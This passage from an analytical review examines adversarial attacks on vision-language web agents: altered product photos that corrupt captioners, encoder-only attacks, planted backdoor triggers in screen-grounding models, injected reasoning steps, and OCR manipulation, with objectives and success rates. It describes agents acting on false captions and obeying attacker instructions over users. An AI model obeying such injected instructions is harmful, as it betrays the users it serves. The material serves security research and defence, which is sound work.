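The captioner attack has to backpropagate through the whole captioner, and most of a modern captioner is a language model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, use only the victim's vision encoder. They choose a second photo that shows what they want the model to see, then alter the first to minimise the mean squared difference between the two photos' embeddings. The attacker's text isn't used in this calculation. A seller, for example, could alter a photo of a grey blanket until its embedding nearly matches the embedding of a photo of a red one.

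Attacking only the encoder saves a lot of memory and time because the encoder is small. In the four open models tested, it held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On the two models with the largest share, leaving out the language model cut the memory used on an 80 GB graphics card from 44–47% to 13–16%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image, whereas the full version ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The full version might have succeeded with more time. Bailey and colleagues, who optimised through a whole model, allowed up to 12 hours per image.

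The attack takes less computation but is also less reliable. Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 photos at random, so the attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. They used a small language model to judge whether the resulting description matched the target photo. Of their limits on how much each pixel could change, only the smallest, about 13 of 256 levels, is within the limit Wu and colleagues used. At that limit, the attack succeeded on 41% of pairs with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision. A seller would usually want a much smaller change in the description than from dog to lamp, and might succeed more often.

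Zini and colleagues seem too generous in calling Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust. Their attack failed to make the model write text they had chosen, but when they tried only to make its description wrong, they succeeded in 93% of cases.

In 2017, Chen and colleagues altered photos so that a captioner's image network always assigned them a chosen label, but the captioner used a word related to that label in only 22% to 35% of cases. Matching the whole embedding of a second photo gives the language model more information than a single label does. The language model still determines the wording, so the method is suited to illusioning. A target photo of printed instructions might convey an order, but Zini and colleagues used ordinary photos.

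Attacks on the encoder alone are older than this paper. The CLIP attack does the same with borrowed encoders, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) used a single CLIP encoder to prepare images for tests on closed models, including GPT-5.4. Zini and colleagues assume full access to the victim's own vision encoder, which those attackers don't have. They consider this realistic because developers publish many competitive models openly, and because an image prepared on one model could be used against any system with the same encoder. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, for instance, shares its encoder with the 3-billion-parameter version, so the attacker never needs to load the larger one. A seller who knows that an agent uses an open captioner has the access this attack requires. Zini and colleagues leave transfer to models with other architectures for future work, so a seller facing a closed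 main model still has to rely on substitutes such as CLIP.

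## Is an agent easier to hijack through its captioner than through its main model?

Wu and colleagues compared the captioner attack with the CLIP attack on the main models of 2024 and found that agents were much easier to hijack through the captioner. But the captioner, BLIP-2, had two disadvantages that have little to do with writing captions: its weights were open, and it received the photo by itself rather than as a small part of a screenshot.

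### The 2024 results

The first version of the study, from June 2024, gave separate results for illusioning, where the attacker wants the agent to misperceive a fact:

| Main model (2024) | Captioner attack, agent with BLIP-2 | CLIP attack, agent without captions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 18% |

The captioner attack succeeded roughly three to five times as often, depending on the main model. Some of the gap could be because agents without captions may complete fewer of the users' tasks, and Wu and colleagues found that agents that completed more tasks also tended to be easier to attack. But this would explain the whole gap only if the agents without captions completed about a third as many tasks, which seems unlikely.

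The later version, for ICLR 2025, gives the following results for GPT-4o:

| Attack on the GPT-4o agent (2024) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions typed into the listing's text | 40% |
| Photo altered against BLIP-2, which writes the captions | 31% |
| Photo altered against CLIP, with GPT-4o writing the captions | 19% |
| Photo altered against CLIP, with no captions | 10% |

The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o through the captioner is 48% in the first version and 31% in the second, most likely because the second figure pools both types of goal. If about 55% of the tasks were illusioning, GPT-4o's 48% for illusioning and 11% for goal misdirection would average 31%. The same share turns GPT-4V's 75% and 57% into 67%, which matches the second version. It also turns the CLIP attack's 18% into 10%, provided that the attack never achieved goal misdirection. One assumption about the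 mix of tasks therefore explains all three changes without assuming that GPT-4o became harder to attack.

When a seller could edit the listing's text, typed instructions overrode what the agent saw in 40% of cases, even though every user goal in these tasks required the agent to look at the screenshot. A seller who could upload only a picture succeeded in 31% of cases if the agent had an open captioner.

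### Where the attack is lost

The edge weights show that GPT-4o stopped nearly all the attacks that failed. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of BLIP-2's captions, but only 31% of the attacks reached their goal, so about a third of the corrupted captions led to it. Even an attack that corrupted every caption would have succeeded only about 34% of the time, assuming GPT-4o followed the captions as often as before.

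That average of a third combines two different rates. If the attack corrupted captions equally often for both types of goal, GPT-4o acted on about half of the false facts (48 out of 92) but only about an eighth of the orders (11 out of 92).

When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the CLIP attack corrupted 38% of them and succeeded in 19% of tasks, so again about half of the corrupted captions led to the attacker's goal. The CLIP attack relies almost entirely on false facts, so this figure is comparable to the half above. GPT-4o seems to have been about as likely to act on a false colour in BLIP-2's caption as in its own. The comparison is rough because the altered photo also appeared in the screenshot, which may have helped the attack.

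Most attacks on the self-captioning agent failed because the agent didn't write a false caption. A better method of altering photos to fool closed models could therefore raise the 19% success rate considerably, whereas the captioner attack had little room to improve.

### Open weights or a weak component?

The 2024 tests compare an open captioner with a closed main model, so either the difference in access or the difference in function could explain the result. Self-captioning helps separate these explanations because a closed model then writes the captions.

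Wu and colleagues took the images they had altered to fool BLIP-2 and gave them to agents whose closed models write their own captions. The attack succeeded in only 5% to 6% of tasks, even though these models described the photos one at a time, as BLIP-2 had. Describing photos for another model is evidently not enough to make a component easy to corrupt. The images worked on BLIP-2 because the attacker had fitted them to its weights.

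Images prepared against CLIP worked better on agents that captioned their own photos than on agents that used only the screenshot. In the June 2024 version, they succeeded in 26% to 43% of tasks against self-captioning agents. Their highest success rate against screenshot-only agents was 21%. The captioner attack, which requires the captioner's weights, succeeded in at least 48% of tasks.

For GPT-4o in the later version, replacing BLIP-2 with self-captioning lowered the attack's success rate by 12 percentage points, and removing the captions lowered it by another 9. Access to the captioner's weights and captioning itself therefore seem to matter about equally, though these figures are only rough because the CLIP attack gives so little control over wording. The attacker could hardly deliver written orders without the captioner's weights. GPT-4V followed such orders more than half the time,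 so losing the weights would have lowered the success rate far more with GPT-4V than it did with GPT-4o.

### How much of the screen the photo fills

The remaining difference, between a photo that the main model captions and the same photo in a screenshot, has at least two possible causes. The photo is small in the screenshot, and the page around it often contains text that describes the item correctly. Wu and colleagues tested both with artificial pages that showed four images on a blank background. The first was altered by the CLIP attack, and the others were unaltered pictures of other items. They asked the model to pick the first image that matched the attacker's false description, and they varied the size of the images, the size of the screenshot, and whether text about the original image also appeared.

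| Image and screenshot size (pixels) | Share of the area, if both are square | Success without other text | Success with other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2,048 | 0.4% | 29% | 13% |
| 256 in 2,048 | 1.6% | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 512 | 6% | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 25% | 55% | 38% |

Without other text, the success rate rises steadily with the share of the screen that the image fills. Adding accurate text lowers the rate in every row, by 7 to 23 percentage points. With that text, the larger image in the larger screenshot succeeded more often than the smaller image in the smaller one (33% against 22%), although it filled less of the screen. The image's pixel count therefore seems to matter as well as its share of the screen.

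A captioner that receives only the photo is in the worst position on both counts, because the photo fills its whole input and there is no product title to contradict what the photo appears to show. Some of the captioner's weakness therefore comes from how the builder presents the photo, and a main model that received the photo the same way would share that part of the weakness. Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may be more vulnerable because one picture can take up much of a small screen. Anthropic's zoom function for Claude could have a similar effect when the agent uses it to inspect a product photo, though nobody appears to have tested this.

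Picture size seems to matter even when the attacker has the main model's weights. Han and colleagues used such an attack on an agent called SeeAct, testing it with five open main models. They succeeded in 90% to 98% of cases on retail sites but only 69% to 80% on home-services sites. They point out that the home-services listings often had smaller pictures packed more closely together. Users on those sites also tended to ask for something a picture can't show, such as a babysitter with experience, so size may not be the whole explanation.

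### When the attacker has both models

The October 2026 tests by Han and colleagues in VisualWebArena's shop come closest to a comparison with equal access, because the main model, CogVLM, and the captioner, BLIP-2, both have open weights. The attack through CogVLM succeeded in about 96% of cases and the one through BLIP-2 in about 9%, so the agent was much easier to hijack through its main model.

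The captioner attack probably did poorly in large part because CogVLM responds weakly to written instructions. Han and colleagues also tried appending an instruction to the item's text on the page, which required no captioner. This worked in 9.6% of cases when the agent used the accessibility tree and in 4.8% when it used a screenshot with numbered elements. A corrupted caption reaches the main model as text, so it is unlikely to work much better than text typed into the page. With GPT-4o in 2024, the success rates of the two attacks were also fairly close, at 31% and 40%. Controlling an open captioner appears to help an attacker about as much as being able to write on the page, and how much either helps depends on the main model.

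The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the captioner attack. Han and colleagues used the captions to give an instruction, and GPT-4o followed instructions in captions far less often than it acted on false information in them. They also scored a single click instead of the whole run, though this may not matter much. When they ran SeeAct through to the final purchase or booking on public websites, the success rate of their own attack fell only from 90.0% to 86.9%.

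Having the main model's weights doesn't guarantee success either. An earlier attack called Chameleon also calculates gradients through the main model, but it reached only 18.4% and 16.6% in the same shop. Han and colleagues attribute this to Chameleon's target, a fixed command that names one numbered element. If that element's number changes between versions of the page, the command points to the wrong one.

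The agents of 2024 were therefore easier to hijack through the captioner, mainly because it was open while the rest of the system was closed. The captioner also received the photo unaltered, which made the attack easier still. Replacing the closed main model with an open one would remove the attacker's reason to prefer the captioner, but only by making the main model easier to attack.

### Backdoors in the vision part and the language part

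In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two parts of one model while giving the attacker the same access to both. Their attack is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker plants during training and activates later with a trigger. They trained Qwen2-VL, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model, to locate buttons and other elements on a screen. In 10% of the training examples, they added a 20-by-20-pixel patch of noise at a random place and replaced the correct location with the patch's location. The trained model works normally until the patch appears, and then points to the patch regardless of which element it was asked to find.

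To compare the parts, Ye and colleagues trained only the vision part or only the language part on the poisoned data and froze the other. These are the success rates for the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Test | Backdoor in the vision part | Backdoor in the language part |
|---|---|---|
| Locating screen elements, on average | 96% | 88% |
| Shopping tasks on a phone, after further training on clean data | 83% | 50% |
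| Web tasks planned by GPT-4o | 84% | 57% |
| Desktop tasks planned by GPT-4o | 39% | 24% |

The vision part was the better target throughout, and its advantage grew after further training on clean data. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the language backdoor then succeeded 17% of the time on the phone shopping tasks, compared with 74% for the vision backdoor. In a separate test, clean data equal to 30% of the original training set cut the language backdoor's success rate from 80% to 40%, while even 50% barely affected the vision backdoor.

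This is better evidence about components than the 2024 tests because the attacker's access is the same in every column, but it addresses a narrower question. Finding a patch on a screen is a visual task, so it isn't surprising that the vision part learned it more thoroughly. That gives no reason to think the vision part would also be the better place to plant an instruction to upvote a post. The attacker must also get poisoned examples into a model's training data, which is well beyond an ordinary seller's abilities. Ye and colleagues note that a product picture would then be enough to carry the trigger.

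The tests with GPT-4o as planner are the most relevant to current agents. The attack corrupted only the open grounder that located the elements GPT-4o named, but on web tasks most clicks still landed on the attacker's patch. Some agents in 2026 still use this kind of grounder, so a small open helper can still undermine a closed main model, as in 2024, even though the captioner has disappeared.

### Interference with reasoning

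In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (CVPR 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues found the input side less vulnerable than the stages after it. Their test system, in which one master agent directs six others that share 13 tools, answered 5,984 questions about photos. Their framework, HAM3, divides attacks into three layers. Perception attacks alter the image, the question or both. Communication attacks impersonate agents, block messages or falsify shared memory. Reasoning attacks interfere with the steps an agent takes to reach its answer, for example by inserting misleading steps.

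Inserting reasoning steps was the most effective attack in most configurations. Against agents that used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and alternated between reasoning and acting, it succeeded on 78.3% of the questions that they otherwise answered correctly, compared with 60.8% for the best perception attack. With GPT-4o, the figures were 65.0% and 43.2%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that interference with reasoning is more persistent than altered content, but their results better support the claim that it is more damaging. Several agents ended up with the same or consistent wrong answers in 58.8% of failures after perception attacks and 58.4% after reasoning attacks, so a misleading input spread through the system about as readily as a corrupted chain of reasoning. The difference in damage also depended on how the agents worked. It was small when they reflected on their attempts, with accuracy falling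 from 61% to 33% under perception attacks and to 31% under reasoning attacks.

Differences in the attacker's access complicate this comparison even more than the one between captioner and main model. Unlike a seller who uploads a photo, someone who can write a false step into an agent's reasoning has already got past every component that might have stopped it. The perception attacks also assume more than a seller could do. They included visible edits and text written over the image, and the strongest also changed the user's question. In one example, a question about which animal a woman was riding became one about the colour of her horse.

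A captioner attack doesn't fit neatly into any one of these layers, because it begins with an altered image but reaches the main model as a message from another component. HAM3's results are at least consistent with the idea that false information does more harm when it enters closer to the decision. An open captioner lets a seller who controls only pixels insert false information one step closer to that decision.

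### Main models since 2024

Few researchers have repeated the attacks from VWA-Adv on newer main models. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used the CLIP attack as a baseline. The agents saw a page of eight films or products, several of which suited the request, and chose one. The attacker's item was picked at random, so an attack with no effect would succeed 12.5% of the time. The CLIP attack succeeded 16% to 20% of the time with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini, and 10% to 14% of the time with two open models, Qwen-2.5-VL-32B and Pixtral-Large. Each figure comes from 100 rounds, so chance alone could easily move it six percentage points either way, and even the 20% is only just outside that range.

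In a second test, Jiang and colleagues measured how often agents chose the item before and after the attack. These agents had no photo captioner like BLIP-2, and the original CLIP attack hardly worked on them. It raised GPT-4.1's rate from 7.1% to 8.2% and left Qwen-2.5-VL's at 4.7%.

Their own image attack did better. It uses 19 encoders instead of the original's four, draws 12 of them at random for each step, and halves the limit on how much each pixel can change. On single photos, the attack changed what GPT-4o perceived in 65.8% of cases and what GPT-4.1 perceived in more than half. On a full page of items, it raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 chose the attacker's item only from 11.8% to 18.8%. Qwen-2.5-VL was easier to influence, and its rate rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. Changing a choice is harder than making a model see an apple as an orange, so the single-photo and full-page results aren't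 strictly comparable, but the drop for GPT-4.1 resembles the one Wu and colleagues saw between single photos and screenshots.

Changing the text on the page was much more effective than changing the picture. When Jiang and colleagues rewrote only the item's description, GPT-4.1 chose the item in 67% of the shopping rounds. When they also altered the picture, the rate rose to 71%. A component that converted a seller's image into text would therefore still have been useful to an attacker in 2025.

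*WAInjectBench* (2025) reused 298 images altered with the VWA-Adv attack, but it used them to test prompt-injection detectors, not to see whether newer agents obey the injections. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have rerun the full set of 200 tasks on main models from 2025 or 2026 with an attacked captioner, so it isn't known whether a current closed model would act on a third of corrupted captions, as GPT-4o did, or on almost none. The agents that Jiang and colleagues tested did use an open screen parser, OmniParser-V2, to write text for the main model. But their attacker had no access to the agent's internals, so they didn't try to calculate gradients through the parser.

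## Why does the main model follow a caption that the image contradicts?

In 2024, GPT-4o acted on about half of the false facts in BLIP-2's captions, even though its screenshot also showed the photos. The altered photos don't explain this. When Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4V an altered photo without the caption, it described the photo correctly in 95% of cases and never gave the attacker's caption. When the false caption appeared beside the photo, GPT-4V usually acted on it.

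Suppose the user asks for the cheapest red blanket and the page lists a dozen blankets. One of them is grey and costs $12, and the cheapest red one costs $18. The main model receives a screenshot that shows the grey blanket as a small picture, and an outline of the page that gives its name, its price and the caption "a red blanket". If the model relies on the picture, it buys the $18 blanket, but if it relies on the caption, it buys the grey one and, as far as it can tell, has done what the user asked. The other captions on the page are accurate, so they give the model no reason to distrust this one.

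In many of the attacks, the image doesn't contradict the caption. Of the twelve target texts that Wu and colleagues print, only two simply misdescribe a picture. Five make a claim about something a photo can't show, such as the seller's name, a car's mileage or an item's place in a list. One of these gives a jet ski's price as $500, which contradicts the $3,500 label on the page rather than the photo. The remaining five are instructions, such as to upvote a post, which a photo can't contradict.

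### Can the model see the detail at all?

GPT-4V may have described the photos well only because it received them separately. In the agent's screenshot the photo was small, and the model might not have been able to make out the colour. It would then have had to rely mostly on the caption.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, tested whether models follow false page text even when they can read the screen. They took real web pages and changed one string in the underlying page structure, leaving the screenshot as it was. In one case, a button reads "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the structure. They asked each model what the button said, first with only the screenshot and then with both, and the model had to choose from a list of answers. The results for 120 such items were:

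| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Followed the false text when given both | Followed it on items it had read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% |

The last column matters most here because it excludes every item that the model had misread on the screen. GPT-4o still gave the false answer for more than two thirds of the remaining items. For the four open models, Zhang and colleagues also checked that the model could read the item from a tight crop, which changed the last column by at most six percentage points. Misreading the screen therefore can't be the whole explanation.

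Deleting only the false string made the open models return to the answer shown on the screen far more often than deleting an equal amount of other content did. A gradient analysis indicated that the models had processed the visual evidence but that the text overrode it.

The effect also occurs without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues collected 225 mismatches from 38 live websites, including tickers and clocks that had changed between the capture of the page structure and the screenshot. Where the text held an outdated value, models followed it in up to 88% of cases. In live tasks of several steps, one such conflict at the first step usually led to failure. Agents rarely noticed the mistake later, and they recovered on their own at most 3% of the time.

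These rates may overstate how often a model would follow a caption that gets a blanket's colour wrong. The table covers conflicts between words on the screen and words in the page structure. When the conflict was over whether something was an icon or a switch, the more capable models mostly followed what was visible on the screen. Judging a colour is probably closer to that case than to reading a written label, though nobody appears to have tested captions about product photos in this way.

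### Do models trust text more than images?

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models questions about images together with a text that was accurate, false or irrelevant. They counted only cases in which the model would have given different answers from the text alone and from the image alone. Among the responses that matched one or the other, these are the shares that followed a false text:

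| Model | Everyday photos | Documents | Mathematics with images | Brand of a website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

Deng and colleagues call this tendency to trust text over the image "blind faith in text". The term describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B well, since its accuracy on everyday photos fell from 79% to 29% when the text was false. But GPT-4o hardly fits the description, because it sided with the image more often than not in every column of the results. In the website test, the false brand name in the page's HTML almost never misled GPT-4o.

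This is hard to reconcile with the 72% that Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Deng and colleagues warned the models that the text could contain errors, while Zhang and colleagues used a neutral prompt. A website's brand is also usually visible in several places on a screenshot, whereas the label on one button appears once. A web agent is closer to Zhang and colleagues' experiment in both respects, because its captions usually come without a warning and the blanket's colour may be visible only in one small picture.

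Other studies disagree about whether models favour the text or the image. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found that models leaned towards the text on simple questions and towards the image on complex ones. That pattern would favour the caption for a question as simple as "Is this blanket red?" Depending on the model and the task, the gap ranged from 57 percentage points in favour of the image to 74 in favour of the text. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), InternVL3 leaned strongly towards the image, although a model from the same family followed the text more than any other model tested by Zhang and colleagues.

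Some of what looks like trust in text is a preference for a particular answer. If a model answers "red" when the caption says red and the photo shows grey, it may favour "red" regardless of the caption. *The Illusion of Grounding* checked for this by swapping which answer the text supported and which the image supported. Depending on the model, 28% to 41% of the pairs reflected such a preference. An experiment that tried only one direction would have counted all of those as text-following. A user's request for a red blanket might also give the main model a slight preference for "red", but that is speculation.

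### Stronger evidence or a bias?

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) offer an account that would explain much of this disagreement. They took 2,765 questions for which a passage and an image supported different answers, then blurred the image by varying amounts and replaced varying numbers of words in the passage. All four open models they tested shifted gradually towards whichever source remained clearer. On images of documents, even mild blur moved Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's.

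They fitted a simple formula to these shifts:

s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here s is the log odds that the model chooses the text's answer over the image's when it has both. The prior, π₀, is the same quantity when it has neither. The text evidence, e_T, is how far the text alone moves the log odds from the prior, and e_V is the same for the image. e_V is usually negative because the image supports the other answer. The two β values are the weights on the text and image evidence. If they are equal, the model discounts neither source relative to the other.

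In an invented example, a model has no prior preference between "red" and "grey" and gives the caption and the picture a weight of 1 each. The caption alone makes "red" 50 times as likely as "grey", and the small picture alone makes "grey" 10 times as likely as "red". Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so with both sources the model favours "red" by five to one. If the picture were larger and made "grey" 100 times as likely as "red", the model would favour "grey" by two to one, even with the same weight on the caption.

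In held-out tests, the formula explained between 69% and 86% of the variation in the models' preferences. A rule in which the model follows only its more confident source did clearly worse, so the models seem to combine both sources.

On clean inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Barua and colleagues expected this, since the text states the answer while the model has to work it out from the image. Qwen3.5-4B weighted text only about two thirds as heavily as images. But on photos of real-world scenes, its text evidence was 2.9 times as strong, so the text still counted for almost twice as much. On documents, the text evidence was only 1.4 times as strong, so the image counted for slightly more.

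This suggests that the small picture and the explicit caption matter mostly in combination. A thumbnail weakens the visual evidence roughly as blur does, and a caption is about as direct as evidence can be. Text had the same influence on the synthetic pages in the 2024 tests, but there it worked against the attacker, because accurate text beside a doctored picture lowered the success of the CLIP attack. The formula comes from small open models choosing between two given answers, so applying it to GPT-4V or a current closed model is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement.

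Some models also have a real bias toward text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text up to 1.4 times the weight of images in the main fits, though the estimate depends on how the model is fitted. Deng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on far more pure text than text with images, based on a theoretical argument that holds only under certain assumptions. Their experiments do show that training can change the tendency. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples raised its accuracy with false text from 29% to 71%, while asking it to focus on the image raised it only to 34%. The order of the inputs also matters, as Phi3.5 followed the text more when it came before the image.

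### Believing a description and obeying an instruction

None of this explains why a model would obey an instruction in a caption. The photo shows that the blanket is grey, but not whether the model should leave a comment. Whether the model obeys depends on whose instructions it treats as binding.

The main model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page with its captions as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins, but the model has to learn that instructions on the page carry no authority. If it hasn't learned this well, it can follow an instruction in a caption much as it would follow one from the user. The user has probably never seen the caption, so they can't object to it.

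The results for GPT-4o suggest that acting on false captions and following an attacker's instructions are separate weaknesses. Through the captioner, the attacker made GPT-4o act on a false fact in 48% of tasks but pursue a different goal in only 11%. The figures for GPT-4V were 75% and 57%, so the newer model was about a third less likely to act on false facts but about four fifths less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to rank instructions by their source. Such training would explain why the second rate fell more, because a false caption such as "a red blanket" contains no instruction for the model to rank lower.

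Two differences between the categories make the gap harder to interpret. Three of the printed texts that misstate a fact also tell the model to ignore the correct figure or position on the page, so the 48% may include some cases where the model was following an instruction. Changing the agent's goal can also require an extra action, such as adding a comment, while a false fact only requires the agent to continue its task. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than four to one, particularly since it was so much smaller with GPT-4V.

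If the model follows injected instructions regardless of what the image shows, giving it the image shouldn't help much against them. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small test of this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. Injections succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the agent had only the accessibility tree and in 11 of 105 when it also had a screenshot. There were too few successes to detect a moderate effect, but the results give no sign that the screenshot protected the agent.

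False descriptions in captions are probably harder to eliminate than orders. A builder can reasonably want the main model to ignore every order in a caption, but not the description of the picture, since the captioner is there to provide it.

### When images mislead more than captions

*VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) reports a result that seems to suggest the opposite. It studies an attacker who posts a series of genuine images with accurate captions, selected and ordered so that together they suggest something false. For example, photos of residents waiting and of a rescue boat leaving can suggest that the crew abandoned them, if the attacker leaves out the evacuation in between. The model reads the whole feed and then judges whether the false claim is true.

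In one of the eight domains, Aerospace Operations, Hu and colleagues separated the images from the captions and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna:

| What the model received | Accepted the false claim |
|---|---|
| Images only | 72% |
| Captions only | 42% |
| The mixed feed as published | 64% |

The images alone were much more persuasive than the captions alone, and adding the captions weakened the attack. This suggests that models do not always defer to text.

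But the captions in this experiment accurately describe each image. The false claim lies in the connection the model draws between the images. Hu and colleagues suggest that the captions make clear what is visible, which makes a misleading story less likely. If so, the model was again relying on text, but this time the text was accurate. No caption in the experiment contradicts its image, so the experiment can't show which one the model would follow.

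The comparison is also small, with 38 cases and five responses to each, and it measures the model's conclusions rather than an agent's actions. Still, it shows that an attacker can mislead a recent model without giving it any false text. The seller of the grey blanket couldn't use the method as it stands, because it needs a sequence of 5 to 12 posts and the seller controls only one picture.

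## How do text recognition and image resizing let hidden instructions in?

Besides captions, an agent can get text from a picture through optical character recognition (OCR). If the photo of the blanket shows a sewn-in label, OCR can extract the label's wording, and the main model then reads it alongside the captions. This can go wrong in three ways. The OCR program can misread lettering that a person would read correctly. It can correctly read lettering that is too faint for a person to notice. Or an earlier step, such as shrinking the photo, can produce lettering that wasn't visible in the original. Better OCR helps only against misreading. In the other two cases it makes the attack more reliable, because the attacker wants the program to read the text correctly.

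### Making the program misread

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, then one of the most widely used open-source OCR programs. Tesseract cuts a page into lines and runs each line through a neural network, which gives every character a probability at each of many positions across the line. There are more positions than characters, so the program removes blanks and repeats at the end. For example, c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Many such sequences collapse into the same text, and the probability of the text is their sum:

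p(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x)

Here x is the image of the line, t is the text, and a runs over every sequence that collapses into t. Song and Shmatikov had Tesseract's weights, so they could calculate a gradient through this sum. They altered the image to minimise

−c · log p(t′ | x′) + ‖x − x′‖²

where t′ is the attacker's text, x′ is the altered image, and c sets how much the text matters compared with keeping the image unchanged. The captioner attack works in much the same way, except that it puts a fixed limit on each pixel instead of penalising the total change.

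One attack on Tesseract, a text recognition program, used 120 pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, such as "ascend" and "descend", rendered in 16 font styles. In 14 of these styles, Tesseract read at least 90% of the altered words as their opposites. The attack also worked on whole documents. In one email, Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19. In another, it read "increase" as "decrease" in two places, which reversed a statement about troop numbers.

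The misread text then caused errors in other programs. Song and Shmatikov tested a classifier on film reviews they knew to be vulnerable to the changed wording, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on one collection and to 0% on another. The wording didn't have to make sense, because no person was going to read it. A large language model would probably be better at detecting garbled text than those small classifiers were, but a wrong date or price can look like normal text.

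An attacker who makes text recognition misread a line has less control over the output than one who corrupts a caption. Song and Shmatikov chose target words that differed from the originals by only a few letters. Tesseract's network also produces one set of probabilities for every three pixels of a line's width, so a short line can't yield a long text. A captioner, by contrast, can write a hundred words about a photo with no lettering in it. Altering a label is therefore better suited to giving a false size or price than to inserting an instruction to upvote a post.

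The alterations usually didn't survive printing and scanning either, because Tesseract rejected images with changes large enough to last. A seller who uploads a file wouldn't have this problem.

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) tested Tesseract, a text recognition program, on black-and-white images of single four-letter words. For about half of the images, flipping one pixel made Tesseract read a different English word. The test counted any other dictionary word as a success, so it doesn't show that an attacker could choose which word Tesseract reads.

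### A newer recogniser that returns only text

Newer OCR models work more like captioners. DeepSeek-OCR, an open model, encodes a page as a few hundred vectors and then writes it out token by token. Sun, Li and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (August 2026) as if it were a closed online service. Their attacker could submit an image and see the returned text, but not probabilities or gradients.

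With only text to go on, the attacker needs some way to tell whether a change to the image helped. Sun and colleagues scored the similarity of two texts, a and b:

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

M is the number of characters in the blocks that the texts share, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the texts. For example, "red blanket" and "grey blanket" share 10 characters and have lengths of 11 and 12, so their similarity is 2 × 10 / (11 + 12) = 0.87. An attacker tries to lower a transcription's similarity to the original one to ruin it, or to raise its similarity to a particular text to produce that text.

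The program then finds a direction by trial. It adds a faint random pattern to the whole image, subtracts the same pattern from a second copy, and compares the results:

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)] / (2h) · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is one of q random patterns, h is its strength, L is the score that the attacker wants to lower, and ĝ is the estimated gradient. If adding a pattern gives a lower score than subtracting it, the next image moves towards that pattern. Sun and colleagues used four patterns per step and at most 20 steps, so the attack takes at most 181 queries per page, however many pixels the page has.

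The method stops making progress when the model returns the same text for both copies of the image, because the difference is then zero and the attacker learns nothing from the two queries. This can happen when the image is saved as a JPEG, since rounding and compression can erase a faint pattern before the model receives it.

Sun and colleagues' attack failed by the standard they had set beforehand, which was to reduce the similarity to 0.05 or less. None of the nine English pages they completed met it. Their attempts to insert chosen text into Chinese pages did not change the output.

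They did see dramatic failures on the developer's demonstration pages, which they excluded from the count. One transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model began repeating itself, and its similarity to the original fell to 0.057, still just above the threshold. On another page, the phrase they tried to insert never appeared, but the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151.

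Zero out of nine is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. To meet the threshold, an attack must destroy nearly the whole page, so changing one price on an otherwise perfect invoice would count as a failed attack. The failure to insert chosen text is more reassuring, since a seller would want to do that. But the pilot was unfinished and lacked the planned comparisons with random noise and ordinary compression. Sun and colleagues also didn't try an attack that uses the model's weights, which anyone can download. Such attacks easily control open captioners, so DeepSeek-OCR would probably do much worse against one.

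### Is it safer to read documents without OCR?

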